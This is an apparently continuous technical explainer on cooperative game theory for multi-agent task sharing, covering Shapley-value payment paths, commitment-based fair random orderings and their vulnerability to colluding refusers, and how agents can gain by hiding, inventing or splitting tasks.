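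Lim calls the sequence of payments a payment path, which is voluntary if no agent ever gains by waiting. He proves that in a convex game, paying each agent its contribution as it joins gives a voluntary path only if each agent's contribution is the same whichever group it joins, in which case cooperation saves nothing. Contributions that grow with the group make the Shapley value stable, but they also make agents want to wait. If contributions never rise as the group grows, agents have no reason to wait.

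The Shapley value can still be the final result if the agents receive the money at different times. Lim's general solution is to keep an account for each member and to update all the accounts whenever somebody joins. On the tree, the postmen could always divide the current saving equally:

- The first postman joins, and his account stands at 0.
- The second joins and adds 6. Each of the two accounts now stands at 3.
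- The third joins and adds another 6. All three accounts now stand at 4.

Each postman ends up with 4 no matter when he joins, so he gains nothing by waiting. The same method works for any division of the full saving, as long as agents can be required to pay money back. If a new member reduces what an existing member's account should hold, the existing member pays the difference.

Lim also looks for the voluntary path that changes the original payments least, measured by the sum of the squared changes. On the tree, his formula has the second postman give 2.4 of his 6 to the first, and the third give 1.6 to each of the other two. The first, second and third postmen then end up with 4, 5.2 and 2.8. An agent who refuses the first place is equally likely to get 5.2 or 2.8, an average of 4, which is what he gets by accepting, so he has no reason to refuse. Each postman's average over all orders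 is still 4.

Postmen without money could record these transfers as they join and settle them in one lottery at the end. The first would have a 10/30 probability of walking the 12-unit round, the second 7/30 and the third 13/30.

Making agents willing to join can conflict with keeping them from leaving as a group. In Lim's three-player example, players 1 and 2 create a value of 1 together and player 3 adds nothing. Lim requires that existing members split equally whatever the newcomer doesn't keep, and then finds the voluntary path closest to the original payments. Player 3 ends up with 1/12 and the other two share 11/12. Those two could earn the full 1 without player 3, so the division isn't in the core, even though the game is convex.

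Related research covers agents who choose when to arrive, such as investors in a start-up. According to *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (2025), Ge and colleagues introduced the formal model and found that paying each newcomer its contribution can reward agents for arriving late. They also found that recalculating the Shapley value after every arrival can reduce what an earlier member has already earned. They showed that in some games, no rule can both reward early arrival and give every agent its Shapley value on average when the order of arrival is random.

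The result is better when agents share costs. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (2024) constructs a rule of this kind for every cost function that never falls as more agents join. The rule maps the actual order of arrival to a different order and charges each agent the cost it would add in that second order. The cost of pooled tasks never falls as agents join, so the result also covers the postmen.

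Zlotkin and Rosenschein's mechanism doesn't need this correction when all the agents are present before the draw. Their places in the joining order don't depend on when they arrived, so they gain nothing by arriving late, as long as nobody can influence the draw.

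## Can agents draw the random order without a trusted party?

The random permutation mechanism is fair only if every joining order is equally likely. An agent that joins first gains nothing, so a group of agents has an incentive to make an outsider join first. On the tree with a trunk road and three branches, the postmen gain 0, 6 and 6 in order of joining, so each expects to gain 4 from a fair draw. If postmen 2 and 3 could make postman 1 join first every time, they would gain 12 between them instead of 8, and he would gain nothing.

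Someone all the agents trust could draw the order by shuffling a pack of cards, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein want to avoid a central decision maker, because a system that relies on one node stops when that node fails. They also require that the other agents must not be able to force any one agent to go first, even if they all work together.

### Commitment schemes

Agents can draw the order jointly if each contributes some randomness and chooses it before seeing the others' contributions. Otherwise, the last agent to send its contribution can pick one that gives the result it wants. Some agent always goes last, because messages on a network never arrive at exactly the same moment.

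A commitment scheme is a cryptographic method that lets an agent fix a message now and reveal it later. The agent first publishes a scrambled version of the message, and later publishes the information that unlocks it. The scheme must be hiding, so that nobody learns the message before the agent unlocks it, and binding, so that the agent can't unlock a different message.

One common scheme uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any message into a short string and can't feasibly be reversed. An agent adds a long random number to the end of its message and publishes the hash of the two together. Later it publishes the message and the number, and everyone checks that they give the same hash. Three agents can join in only six orders, so without the random number anyone could hash all six and see which one matched.

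In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's version, an agent encrypts a message with a private key, sends it, and sends the key afterwards. Encryption hides the message but doesn't always prevent the sender from later passing it off as a different one. In the one-time pad, for example, the key is a random string as long as the message, and for any encrypted text and any message of that length, some key decrypts one into the other. An agent using it could wait for everyone else's keys and then publish a false key that decrypts its own text into an order it prefers. The protocol therefore needs either an encryption method that gives each encrypted text only one possible decryption, or a commitment scheme, which is designed to hold the sender to the original message.

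### The 1994 protocol

The protocol has four steps:

1. Each agent picks a joining order at random, and a key.
2. It encrypts the order and broadcasts the result.
3. Once it has received everyone's encrypted order, it broadcasts its key.
4. Each agent decrypts all the orders and combines them into one.

To combine the orders, the agents treat each one as an instruction for rearranging a list. Suppose the list starts as 1, 2, 3. Postman 1's instruction swaps the first two places, which gives 2, 1, 3. Postman 2's instruction moves the last entry to the front, which gives 3, 2, 1. Postman 3's instruction swaps the last two places, which gives 3, 1, 2. Postman 3 therefore joins first and postman 2 last.

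The encryption protects only these random instructions, and only until the agents publish their keys. Every agent's tasks stay public, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave private tasks to future research.

The result is fair if at least one agent is honest and everyone reveals. Suppose postman 1 picks his instruction at random and the other two conspire. Whatever they committed to, each of his six possible instructions leads to a different final order. His six choices are equally likely, so the six final orders are too. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (Chan, Kuang and Xue, 2024) calls this protocol NaivePerm and proves the result for any number of agents.

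The argument also assumes that the others' instructions don't depend on his. Postman 2 can break that condition by copying postman 1's encrypted message without reading it, waiting for postman 1's key and then broadcasting the same key. Suppose he does this while postman 3 commits to leaving the list as it is. The agents then apply postman 1's instruction twice. A swap applied twice undoes itself, so the list returns to its starting order in four cases out of six. If postman 1 was at the top of the starting list, he goes first with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.

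Putting the sender's name inside each sealed message stops plain copying. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) relies on non-malleable commitment schemes, which also prevent an agent from turning another agent's sealed message into a related one of its own.

### Refusing to reveal

A commitment scheme can't force an agent to reveal the order it committed to. The last agent to reveal knows everyone else's order, so it can work out the result with and without its own. If it prefers the result without, it can refuse to reveal. Cryptographers call this a rushing attack, in which a cheating agent waits for the honest agents' messages before deciding what to send.

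Chan and colleagues show that if the agents leave out any order that its owner won't reveal, one refusal can be enough to put an honest agent first. Suppose postmen 2 and 3 commit to shifts instead of random orders. Postman 2's shift moves everyone back one place, with the last going to the front, and postman 3's moves everyone back two. Postman 1 honestly reveals his order, and the agents then apply the shifts to it.

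| Postman 1's place in his own order | Both others reveal | Only postman 2 refuses | Only postman 3 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Last | Second |
| Second | Second | First | Last |
| Last | Last | Second | First |

Each row contains "First", so the colluders can always put the honest agent first, and in one case out of three they can do so without refusing. The same method works with more agents. The colluders commit to shifts of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n − 1, and they can move the honest agent to any place by leaving out the right shift.

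Drawing again after a refusal doesn't solve the problem. If the agents exclude the refuser from contributing to later draws, two colluders can still reject two results. Postman 1 then misses first place only if all three draws put him elsewhere, so he goes first with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

The agents could instead send the refuser to the front, but as Chan and colleagues point out, that still leaves the honest agent in the second-worst place. On the tree, second place is as good as last, so the penalty would protect postman 1. But suppose postman 2's only letter is for a house on a separate road on the other side of the post office, while postmen 1 and 3 still share the trunk. Postman 2 can't save anything by cooperating, so he loses nothing by going first. Postmen 1 and 3 save 6 together, and whichever of them joins later gets all of it, so a fair draw gives each an average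 of 3.

Postman 2 now commits to reversing the list. After postman 1 reveals, postman 2 can choose between the reversed list and the unreversed list with himself moved to the front. Postman 1 is ahead of postman 3 in exactly one of these. If the two colluders have the same owner, that owner collects the whole 6 every time, and postman 1 gets nothing.

### What Blum and Cleve showed

Two agents can make a limited kind of fair draw. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) describes a newly divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Each commits to a 0 or a 1, and then both reveal their numbers. Alice wins if the numbers differ, and Bob wins if they match. Anyone who refuses to reveal forfeits.

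Alice can still influence the result by refusing, but only in Bob's favour, because he then gets the car. That protection is enough for a divorce, and it would be enough for two postmen deciding who joins first. But in a group of three, one agent's forfeit can benefit a partner, as postman 2's refusal does on the separate road.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered a stronger requirement, that a cheat can't bias the coin in either direction. He proved that two parties can't meet it if either may quit early. At every point in the exchange, each party has a default result that it would use if the other stopped responding. The two defaults are independent before any messages are sent and must agree at the end, so at some round one party's default must become correlated with the other's. A cheat can compute its own default in that round and, depending on the result,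 either quit at once or send one more message and quit in the next round, which biases the other party's default in the direction the cheat wants.

Cleve lists 4r + 1 such cheats for a protocol of r rounds and shows that their average bias can't be zero. If honest parties always agree on the result, at least one cheat changes the probability of an outcome by at least 1/(8r + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points in a ten-round protocol. A party can carry out any of these cheats with ordinary computing power and without breaking any codes.

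The limit extends to any number of agents when half or more of them may collude, since each half can act as one party. It also applies to joining orders, because agents could use a fair order to flip a fair coin, with heads if postman 1 comes before postman 2 and tails if not. Cleve had shown that no protocol of this sort can protect an agent against all the others if they can quit, although Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote eight years later that an agent could get this protection just by choosing at random.

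Agents can draw an unbiased random order if more than half of them are honest. Each agent splits its own order into pieces and distributes them so that any majority can reconstruct it, so no agent can bias the draw by refusing to reveal its order. With three postmen, however, two colluders form a majority. Chung and colleagues add that on open networks one user can create any number of identities and so control most of the players.

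Other methods need stronger assumptions. Wu, Asharov and Shi mention a trusted setup and verifiable delay functions in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a known length of time, even on many computers at once, but whose answer is quick to check. If the agents pass their combined orders through one, nobody can find out the result before the deadline for contributing. This works only if no agent has a much faster machine than the others expect.

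Cleve also describes a protocol that makes cheating less rewarding. The two parties toss many coins, one after another, and go by the majority. If a party refuses to reveal, it spoils one toss, which matters only when the others are almost evenly split. With 101 tosses, the other hundred split evenly about 8% of the time, and this chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

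### Averaging over many draws

Chan and colleagues apply a similar remedy to joining orders. The agents run the 1994 protocol many times, work out what each agent contributes in every draw, and give each a share equal to its average contribution. One refusal can ruin only one draw. The colluders can refuse at most C times in all, presumably because everyone sees each refusal and can penalize them for it. Chan, Kuang and Xue (2025) call this limit the violation budget in the published version.

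The number of draws needed depends on Γ, the ratio of an agent's largest possible contribution to its average contribution. On the tree, Γ is 6/4 = 1.5. In a convex game, Γ is never more than n. An agent contributes the most when it joins last, which happens in 1/n of the orders, and its contribution is never negative, so its average is at least 1/n of its maximum.

At worst, a refusal turns the honest agent's best possible draw into a contribution of zero, a loss of Γ times its average. Spread over R draws, C refusals therefore cost it at most ΓC/R of its Shapley value. To keep that fraction below ε, the agents need

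R ≥ ΓC ÷ ε.

With five agents, Γ = 5, one refusal and a permitted loss of 10%, the agents need 50 draws. The guarantee covers expected gains, so the honest agent may still be unlucky in a particular run.

If the agents want the honest agent to get at least 90% of its Shapley value with a probability of 95%, they need far more. Chan and colleagues give the bound

R ≥ (8Γ ÷ ε²) × ln(1/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Here that is 4,000 × ln 20, or about 12,000 draws. Nearly all of them guard against bad luck. If half the permitted loss is set aside for refusals, a single refusal needs only 100 draws, and 12,000 draws could absorb about 120 refusals.

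The guarantee that takes fewer resources suits these agents better. The all-or-nothing deal already assumes that they judge a gamble by its average payoff, so they have little reason to spend more resources on being certain of their odds before a lottery over who does all the work.

Five agents don't need 12,000 draws. They can form only 31 groups, and since all the tasks are public, they can calculate the Shapley value directly, so there is no draw to rig. The table shows when averaging over draws starts to take less work than the direct calculation, assuming Γ = n, one refusal, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

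| Agents | Draws for the guarantee in expectation | Draws for the 95% guarantee | Groups to value for an exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 12,000 | 31 |
| 20 | 200 | 48,000 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 300 | 72,000 | 1.07 billion |

Each draw requires calculating one pooled cost per agent. With 20 agents, the 95% guarantee takes about 960,000 calculations, hardly fewer than the exact method. With 30 agents, it takes about 2.2 million, compared with a billion for the exact method. The guarantee in expectation takes 4,000 calculations for 20 agents, so it becomes worthwhile with far fewer agents.

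Chan and colleagues show that the agents don't need to know in advance how many refusals to expect. Every refusal is visible, so the agents can count refusals as they go and stop once they have made enough draws for the number they have seen. With the figures above, each refusal beyond those already covered would require roughly another 100 draws. A colluder who refused every time could therefore keep the others drawing forever, so something still has to limit refusals.

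One way to do this is to ignore all later orders from any agent that refuses once. An honest agent's own order then always counts, and n − 1 colluders can refuse at most n − 1 times in total. Five agents would need 5 × 4 ÷ 0.1 = 200 draws for the guarantee in expectation. An honest agent whose connection drops would look like a refuser and lose its protection, though it would keep its place in the game.

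### Building the order one place at a time

Chan and colleagues also study SeqPerm, a protocol that penalizes refusal. It fills the places one by one, starting from the worst. When k agents remain, each commits to a number from 0 to k − 1, and then they all reveal their numbers. The remainder when the sum is divided by k determines which agent takes the next place. An agent that refuses gets that place, which is the worst one left.

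Under this rule, colluders can't raise an honest agent's chance of being picked above 1/k. If the total is about to pick the honest agent, a refusal saves it, and otherwise the agent was already safe. On the tree, only first place is bad, so postman 1 gets his full expected gain of 4 however often the others refuse.

It doesn't fully protect postman 1 when postman 2's house is on the separate road, because postman 1 then needs to join after one particular agent, postman 3. If postman 3 is about to take first place, postman 2 can refuse and take it instead, which leaves postmen 1 and 3 equally likely to take the last place. This lowers postman 1's overall probability of joining after postman 3 from 1/2 to 1/3, and his expected gain from 3 to 2. Under the 1994 protocol with the refuser sent to the front, he would gain nothing.

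Colluders have better opportunities in larger groups, where an agent may gain a great deal in a few draws and nothing in the rest. They can save their refusals for the draws in which that agent is about to do well. Chan and colleagues prove that in the worst case SeqPerm needs at least nC ÷ (10ε) draws to give the guarantee in expectation. For five agents, that is at least 5 draws, while 50 are enough for the 1994 protocol. Both figures grow in the same way as agents or refusals are added, so SeqPerm can save at most a constant factor in the worst case. It also takes n − 1 rounds of committing and revealing per draw instead of one.

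Chan and colleagues tested their results on a synthetic game and on one built from co-author records in DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and report that the experiments support the theory. Tests like these can show how quickly the averages settle under a given attack, but not how often agents would attack or what would limit their refusals, and the number of draws depends on both. Easy games need fewer draws than the worst case. On the tree, for example, 15 draws are enough for the guarantee in expectation against one refusal.

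### Draws that nobody gains by rigging

Blum's protocol is fair in a weaker sense than Cleve's, since a cheater can change the result but can't profit from doing so. In 2018, Chung and colleagues extended this idea to larger groups and found that it splits into separate requirements. Maximin fairness requires that no coalition can reduce an honest agent's expected payoff, while cooperative-strategy-proof fairness requires that no coalition can raise its own.

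For a joining order, the two requirements are closely related. The agents' gains always add up to v(N), so whatever a coalition gains, the agents outside it lose. The requirements are therefore identical when only one agent is outside, but with several outside, a coalition might hurt one of them to benefit another without gaining anything itself.

Most of the research concerns a coin toss in which each agent is known to prefer one of the two outcomes. Chung and colleagues show that if at least two agents prefer each outcome, no protocol meets either requirement against a coalition of all but one agent. Wu and colleagues found that a protocol can often leave smaller majority coalitions with nothing to gain. For example, if ten agents prefer heads and two prefer tails, some protocol does this for every coalition of up to nine agents, but none does it for coalitions of ten. Maximin fairness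 is much harder to achieve and nearly always needs an honest majority.

Picking a single winner is easier than drawing a full order. *Game-Theoretic Fairness Meets Multi-Party Protocols*, by Chung, Chan and colleagues, describes a knockout tournament in which each match is decided by one of Blum's coin tosses, and an agent that refuses to reveal its coin loses the match. No coalition of any size can raise its own chance of winning or lower an honest agent's. Eight agents need three rounds. It would save time if everyone committed to all their coins at the start and revealed them together, but a majority coalition could then be certain of winning.

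Klein, Komargodski and Zhu show in *On the (Im)possibility of Game-Theoretically Fair Leader Election Protocols* that with three agents and a single round of committing and revealing, the best possible protocol guarantees an honest agent a 1/4 chance of winning instead of 1/3. With n agents, the guarantee is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so one honest agent among five has a guaranteed chance of 1/16 instead of 1/5.

A joining order is more complicated than a contest with one winner because an agent's gain may depend on both its place and who comes before it. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) comes closer to this case. It lets each agent assign any value to each outcome and shows that a draw can leave a majority coalition with nothing to gain from cheating. One of its protocols guards against coalitions containing most of the agents, and the other against coalitions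 holding most of the total value at stake. The three postmen have six possible orders to value, but ten agents would have 3.6 million, so using such a protocol directly for joining orders would soon become unwieldy.

### The lottery over who does the work

Colluders can also rig the lottery that picks who carries out all the tasks. Suppose the postmen on the tree have drawn the order 1, 2, 3, so one of them should walk the whole 12-unit round, with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Each commits to a number from 0 to 11, and they divide the total by 12. Postman 1 walks if the remainder is 0 to 7, postman 2 if it is 8 or 9, and postman 3 if it is 10 or 11.

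If the agents leave out any number that its owner won't reveal, postmen 2 and 3 can commit to 4 and 8. Together these add 12, which changes nothing. If postman 2 refuses to reveal, the result moves by 8, and if postman 3 refuses, it moves by 4. Whatever number postman 1 reveals, at least one of these three results falls between 0 and 7, so the other two can make him walk 12 units every time. He would have walked only 8 if he had not joined the lottery.

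The agents can prevent this by making a refuser walk the round, the same rule that SeqPerm uses to fill a place. A refusal can then only take the work away from an honest agent, so postman 1 walks with probability 2/3 at most. The colluders don't gain as a group either, because whichever of them refuses has to walk. One round of committing and revealing is enough here because a refuser can always be given the unwanted job. It isn't enough for choosing a winner, because an agent that gives up a prize may be passing it to a partner.

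The unequal odds cause no difficulty under this rule, but they do if agents build the lottery from a series of coin tosses. In *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Sampling*, Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) found that combining game-theoretically fair two-sided tosses doesn't always give a fair draw among more than two outcomes. They give a protocol that works for any odds, even when most agents are dishonest.

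The outside authority that already has to enforce the all-or-nothing deal must also make a refuser walk. It doesn't have to draw lots, only check the published commitments to see who failed to reveal. But it can't always tell a cheat from a postman whose connection failed, and under this rule the postman whose connection failed also walks all 12 units. The agents can reduce this risk by allowing plenty of time to reveal, since a colluder gains nothing by waiting until the deadline.

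## Do agents gain by lying about their tasks?

A fair draw does not protect agents from one that lies about its tasks, because the joining order and the lottery both depend on what the agents declare. A postman, for example, may be the only one who knows what is in his sack. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore add a stage before the negotiation in which all the agents declare their tasks at the same time. The agents then bargain as if every declaration were true.

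Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three lies:

- Hiding a task: a postman keeps quiet about one of his letters.
- A phantom task: he claims to have a letter that doesn't exist and that he couldn't produce if asked.
- A decoy task: he claims to have a letter that doesn't exist, but he can write one if asked.

If the lottery gives the work to another agent, that agent will ask for all the letters, which exposes a phantom letter but not a decoy.

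The original analysis covered two agents. Yagodnick and Rosenschein extended it to any number of agents in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, mainly for the all-or-nothing deal that gives each agent its Shapley value.

### Hiding a task

Suppose only postmen A and B are on the ring road, and A has letters for b and f. If he tells the truth, he walks the 8-unit round with probability 1/2, an average of 4 units. If he hides the letter for f and declares only the one for b, that probability falls to 1/8. But whenever B gets the work, A must still walk 6 units to deliver the letter for f himself. His average walk is then 1/8 × 8 + 7/8 × 6 = 6¼ units.

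Yagodnick and Rosenschein state as a theorem that an agent never gains by hiding tasks in any subadditive domain under this mechanism. The theorem is false as stated, though hiding usually doesn't help. Suppose office 1 has faxes for Tokyo, Paris and Rome, and office 2 has faxes for Paris and Rome. A connection to Tokyo costs 6, and a connection to Paris or Rome costs 2. If both offices tell the truth, office 1 pays the whole cost of Tokyo and half the cost of Paris and Rome, a total of 8.

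If office 1 hides its Paris fax, its declared share is 7 out of a pool of 10, so it gets the work with probability 7/10. In that case it has to connect to Paris for office 2 anyway, so it can send the hidden fax at no extra cost. If office 2 gets the work, office 1 pays 2 for its own call to Paris. Lying lowers office 1's expected cost from 8 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and raises office 2's from 2 to 3.

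The fax domain is concave and the example has only two agents, so the example also contradicts Zlotkin and Rosenschein's earlier claim that no agent gains by lying in a concave domain with all-or-nothing deals. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's proof goes wrong where it replaces a subtracted quantity with a smaller one, which makes the result too large.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. Let L be the hidden tasks, c(L) their cost alone, and d what they would add to the cost of the full pool, which is never more than c(L). An agent joins last in 1/n of the orders, so hiding L lowers its average added cost by at most

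d ÷ n + (1 − 1/n) × c(L).

But the agent still has to do the hidden tasks. They cost it d if the lottery picks it, which happens with some probability p, and c(L) if not, an average of

p × d + (1 − p) × c(L).

If p is 1/n or less, the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the agent can't gain by hiding. Only an agent more likely than average to get the work, such as office 1, can gain.

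### A decoy that pays

Take a map like the one with three lanes to a farm, but with roads 4 units long. Agent 1 has a letter for the far address, and delivering it alone takes 8 units of walking. Agent 2 has a letter for a house halfway along the first road, and delivering it alone takes 4. One agent can deliver both letters in 8 units, so sharing saves 4. With two agents, the Shapley value splits the saving equally. Agent 1 therefore expects to walk 6 units and is assigned both deliveries with probability 6/8 = 3/4.

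Now agent 1 also declares letters for houses halfway along the other two roads. Its own round would still be 8 units, out along one of those roads and back along the other. But a round that reaches the far address can pass only two of the three houses, and the third needs a detour of 4 units, so the declared joint cost rises to 12. For two agents with stand-alone costs c₁ and c₂ and a declared joint cost J, agent 1's probability of getting the work is

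p₁ = (c₁ + J − c₂) ÷ 2J = (8 + 12 − 4) ÷ 24 = 2/3.

If the lottery picks agent 1, it ignores the letters it invented and walks 8 units. On average it walks 2/3 × 8 = 5.33 instead of 6.

This lie takes agent 2's entire gain. Agent 2 has a 1/3 chance of walking 12 units, an average of 4, which is what it would walk alone, so it has no reason to sign. A more cautious liar would put the decoy on the third road only 1 unit from the post office, making the detour 2 units.

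| What agent 1 declares | Declared joint cost | Agent 1's chance of getting the work | Agent 1 walks on average | Agent 2 walks on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8 | 3/4 | 6 | 2 |
| Decoys at 2 units and 1 unit | 10 | 7/10 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Decoys at 2 units each | 12 | 2/3 | 5.33 | 4 |

Agent 2 always loses more than agent 1 gains, because agent 2 sometimes walks extra distance to deliver letters that nobody needed.

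The lie is safe only if agent 1 can produce the letters without effort when agent 2 gets the work, and nobody checks whether agent 1 delivers them when it gets the work itself. An authority that made the chosen agent deliver every declared letter would remove the benefit. In the last row, agent 1 would then walk 2/3 × 12 = 8 units on average, as much as it would alone.

If agent 1 couldn't produce the letters, they would be phantoms, and agent 2 would discover the lie whenever it was assigned the work. In the last row, the lie gains 2/3 of a unit and is exposed one time in three, so a fine equivalent to more than 2 units of walking would deter it. Yagodnick and Rosenschein prove that a phantom always has some chance of being exposed under an all-or-nothing deal, so a large enough fine always deters the lie.

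### Who can gain from decoys?

The formula for two agents can be rewritten as

p₁ = 1/2 + (c₁ − c₂) ÷ 2J.

Declaring more work raises J, which moves both agents' chances towards 1/2. This helps the agent with the higher stand-alone cost, as long as its decoys are on its own route and don't raise that cost. An agent that knows only that the other's tasks cost less than its own, and not what they are, can still be sure that such a lie may help it and can't hurt it.

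With more agents, the liar needs to know much more. Yagodnick and Rosenschein work through a series of examples, some of which look almost the same, and find that a decoy helps the liar in some and hurts it in others. Their exact condition for when a decoy helps involves the cost of every group's tasks. In one example, three agents live on a ring of seven places, with an eighth place on a shortcut across the ring. Agent 1 expects to walk 2.83 units if it tells the truth. A decoy on the shortcut lowers this to 2.72, but a second decoy, at an address another agent already has to visit, raises it to 2.98.

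There is a simpler test that rules out many agents. An agent's chance of getting the work under the Shapley-based deal can be written as

pᵢ = 1/n + B ÷ c(all tasks),

where B depends only on the costs of groups smaller than the full coalition. Decoys can raise B and the cost of the full pool, but can't lower either. If B is zero or negative, they can't reduce the agent's chance. So, as with hiding, only an agent whose chance is already above 1/n can gain. That isn't always enough, as agent 1's second decoy shows: its true chance was 17/42, about 40%.

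In a concave domain, an agent never gains by declaring decoy tasks under the Shapley-based deal, and the proof of this has no gap, unlike the one about hiding tasks. Adding tasks to the pool never increases the extra work that each other agent's tasks create, so the others expect to do no more work than before, even if they sometimes deliver decoys. Someone still has to deliver all the real letters, so the liar can't expect to do less work than before.

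Yagodnick and Rosenschein also show that the whole domain needn't be concave, as long as any extra tasks would cost the full pool no more than they would cost any smaller pool that includes the liar's tasks. But agents can't easily check this condition for a particular encounter, because they know one another's tasks only from declarations that may be false.

### Other kinds of deal

Yagodnick and Rosenschein compare the Shapley-based mechanism with mechanisms that pick the deal with the largest product of the agents' gains, a rule based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. If the agents can use a lottery, the product is largest when everyone gains the same amount. With two agents, the Shapley value also gives equal gains, so the examples with the two offices and the three roads apply to both kinds of mechanism.

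With three or more agents, a lottery can't always produce this equal division, as in the example of the postman on the ring road whose only letter was for b. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's proofs for these mechanisms assume equal shares, so they don't cover such encounters.

Agents can make pure deals, which divide the tasks without a lottery, or mixed deals, in which a lottery decides who gets which batch of tasks. In a modular domain, such as the fax domain, two sets of tasks together cost the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Modular domains are a special kind of concave domain. The table shows where each lie can benefit an agent, with the results for hiding corrected for the fax example.

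| Deal | Hiding | Phantoms | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, Shapley value | Even in modular domains, but only for an agent likely to get the work | Only outside concave domains, and a fine deters them | Only outside concave domains |
| All-or-nothing, largest product | The same | The same | The same |
| Mixed, largest product | Even in modular domains | Only outside concave domains, and a fine deters them | Only outside concave domains |
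| Pure, largest product | Even in modular domains | Outside modular domains, and a fine may not deter them | Outside modular domains |

Pure deals are the easiest to exploit. Suppose three postmen each have letters for the same three houses, on separate roads with round trips of 2, 4 and 4 units. Each would walk 10 units alone. If each takes one house, the postman who gets the nearest house gains 8 and the others gain 6, so each expects to gain 6⅔ if the houses are assigned at random. If postman 1 hides his letter for the nearest house, his declared cost is only 8. The deal that makes the declared gains equal then sends him to that house, where he also delivers the hidden letter, so he always gains 8. With mixed deals, the same lie gives him an average gain of 6.96.

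The two all-or-nothing mechanisms, equal division and the Shapley value, are equally open to lies but differ in stability. Suppose postmen 1 and 2 have letters for the same two houses and walk 8 units each alone, while postman 3 walks 6 units alone on a separate road. Postmen 1 and 2 save 8 units by working together, and postman 3 adds nothing. Equal division gives the first two 5⅓ between them, so they would do better by leaving together. The Shapley value gives them 4 each and postman 3 nothing, which is stable. A liar also needs less information under equal division, since it only has to know that its own tasks take more work than the average of the others'.

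### Posing as several agents

On an open network, an agent can also lie about who it is by registering under several names and dividing its tasks among them. This can lower its costs when savings are divided equally, because every name gets a share. Suppose two offices both have faxes for Tokyo and Paris, and each connection costs 6. Each office would pay 12 alone, or 6 if they shared the connections and divided the savings equally. If office 1 registers as two offices, one for each city, the three names save 12 in total and gain 4 each. Office 1's two names then pay 2 each, so office 1 pays 4 and office 2 pays 8.

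Under the Shapley value, this trick gains nothing, because the offices still divide the cost of each city between the two declared agents that need it. On a tree, it can even increase the agent's share. Suppose a postman has letters on two branches of a trunk road that he shares with one other postman. If he poses as two postmen, he bears two thirds of the trunk's cost instead of half.

The Shapley value is more vulnerable to lying when agents contribute abilities to a job instead of sharing their own work. Suppose a job pays 1 and needs three skills. Agent 1 has two of them and agent 2 has the third. Neither can do the job alone, so each gets 1/2. If agent 1 registers each of its skills under a separate name, the job needs all three names, so each name gets 1/3 and agent 1 collects 2/3.

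Yokoo, Conitzer, Sandholm and colleagues studied this problem in 2005 for open networks, where nobody can tell how many agents are behind a set of names. They found that the Shapley value, the core and the nucleolus are vulnerable to agents that use several names, pose together as one agent or hide skills. They proposed the anonymity-proof core, which bases payments on the skills reported under each name, so that no agent can gain by splitting its skills among names or holding some back.

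In the example, a price of 1/3 per skill has this property. Agent 1 gets 2/3 whether it uses one name or two, so it gains nothing by pretending, and neither agent could earn anything by leaving. This isn't always possible, because the anonymity-proof core, like the ordinary core, can be empty. Yokoo and colleagues therefore defined a relaxed version that is never empty. These solutions take a great deal of computation and storage, even in a compact form. The anonymity-proof Shapley value, proposed later, takes far less of both, always exists and gives a single answer.

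The problem also arises when people pool data to train machine-learning models, where a second copy of the same data adds little or nothing. If two owners hold identical data worth 1, the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If one of them registers a copy under another name, each of the three names gets 1/3, so that owner collects 2/3. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) studies how well common payoff rules resist this kind of copying. The Banzhaf value, one of these rules, averages an agent's contribution over all groups of the other agents, weighting every group equally. It gives each owner 1/2 before the copying and each name 1/4 after it, so the copy earns its owner nothing extra. But the three names then receive only 3/4 in total, and someone has to decide what happens to the remaining 1/4.

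### When agents honestly don't know

Agents can also be wrong about a coalition's value without anyone lying. A firm may not know how good a new partner's drivers are until it has worked with them. Starting in 2004, Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier adapted the core to this situation. In their model, each agent has its own beliefs about what the others can do. Since nobody knows how much a coalition will earn, its members agree on fractions of the result instead of fixed amounts. An arrangement is in the Bayesian core if no group has an alternative that its members, by their own beliefs, expect to be better for them.

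False beliefs can make an unstable arrangement stable. In the three-postmen encounter with an empty core, an equal division of the 4 units gives every pair 2⅔. Any pair could save 3 on its own, so it would do better by leaving. But if all three postmen believe that a pair would save only 2½, nobody wants to leave.

A false belief can also break up a stable coalition. On the ring road, an equal division gives 4 each to A, B and C, and A and B would save exactly 8 as a pair. Suppose A wrongly believes they would save 9, while B knows the true figure. They could agree that B takes 52% and A takes 48%. B expects 4.16 and A expects 4.32, so both want to leave, although together they would save no more than they already receive. A then gets only 3.84 and regrets leaving. If they had negotiated fixed amounts instead, B would have known that 8 couldn't give both of them more than 4.

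Chalkiadakis and Boutilier let agents form coalitions repeatedly and update their beliefs after each result. A would soon correct the mistake, but the three postmen might not correct theirs, because they stay together and never see what a pair can save. A good learning method therefore has to give agents a reason to try partners that don't currently look best.

Agents can gain by inflating the values of their coalitions when they report them, for example to negotiate a division in the kernel. The Bayesian core involves no reports from agents, so it doesn't cover lying.

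### What honesty costs

A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is an agent's best choice when the others do the same. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that a mechanism without this property can't stay efficient, because designers will rebuild their agents to lie and the agents will waste effort trying to outguess one another.

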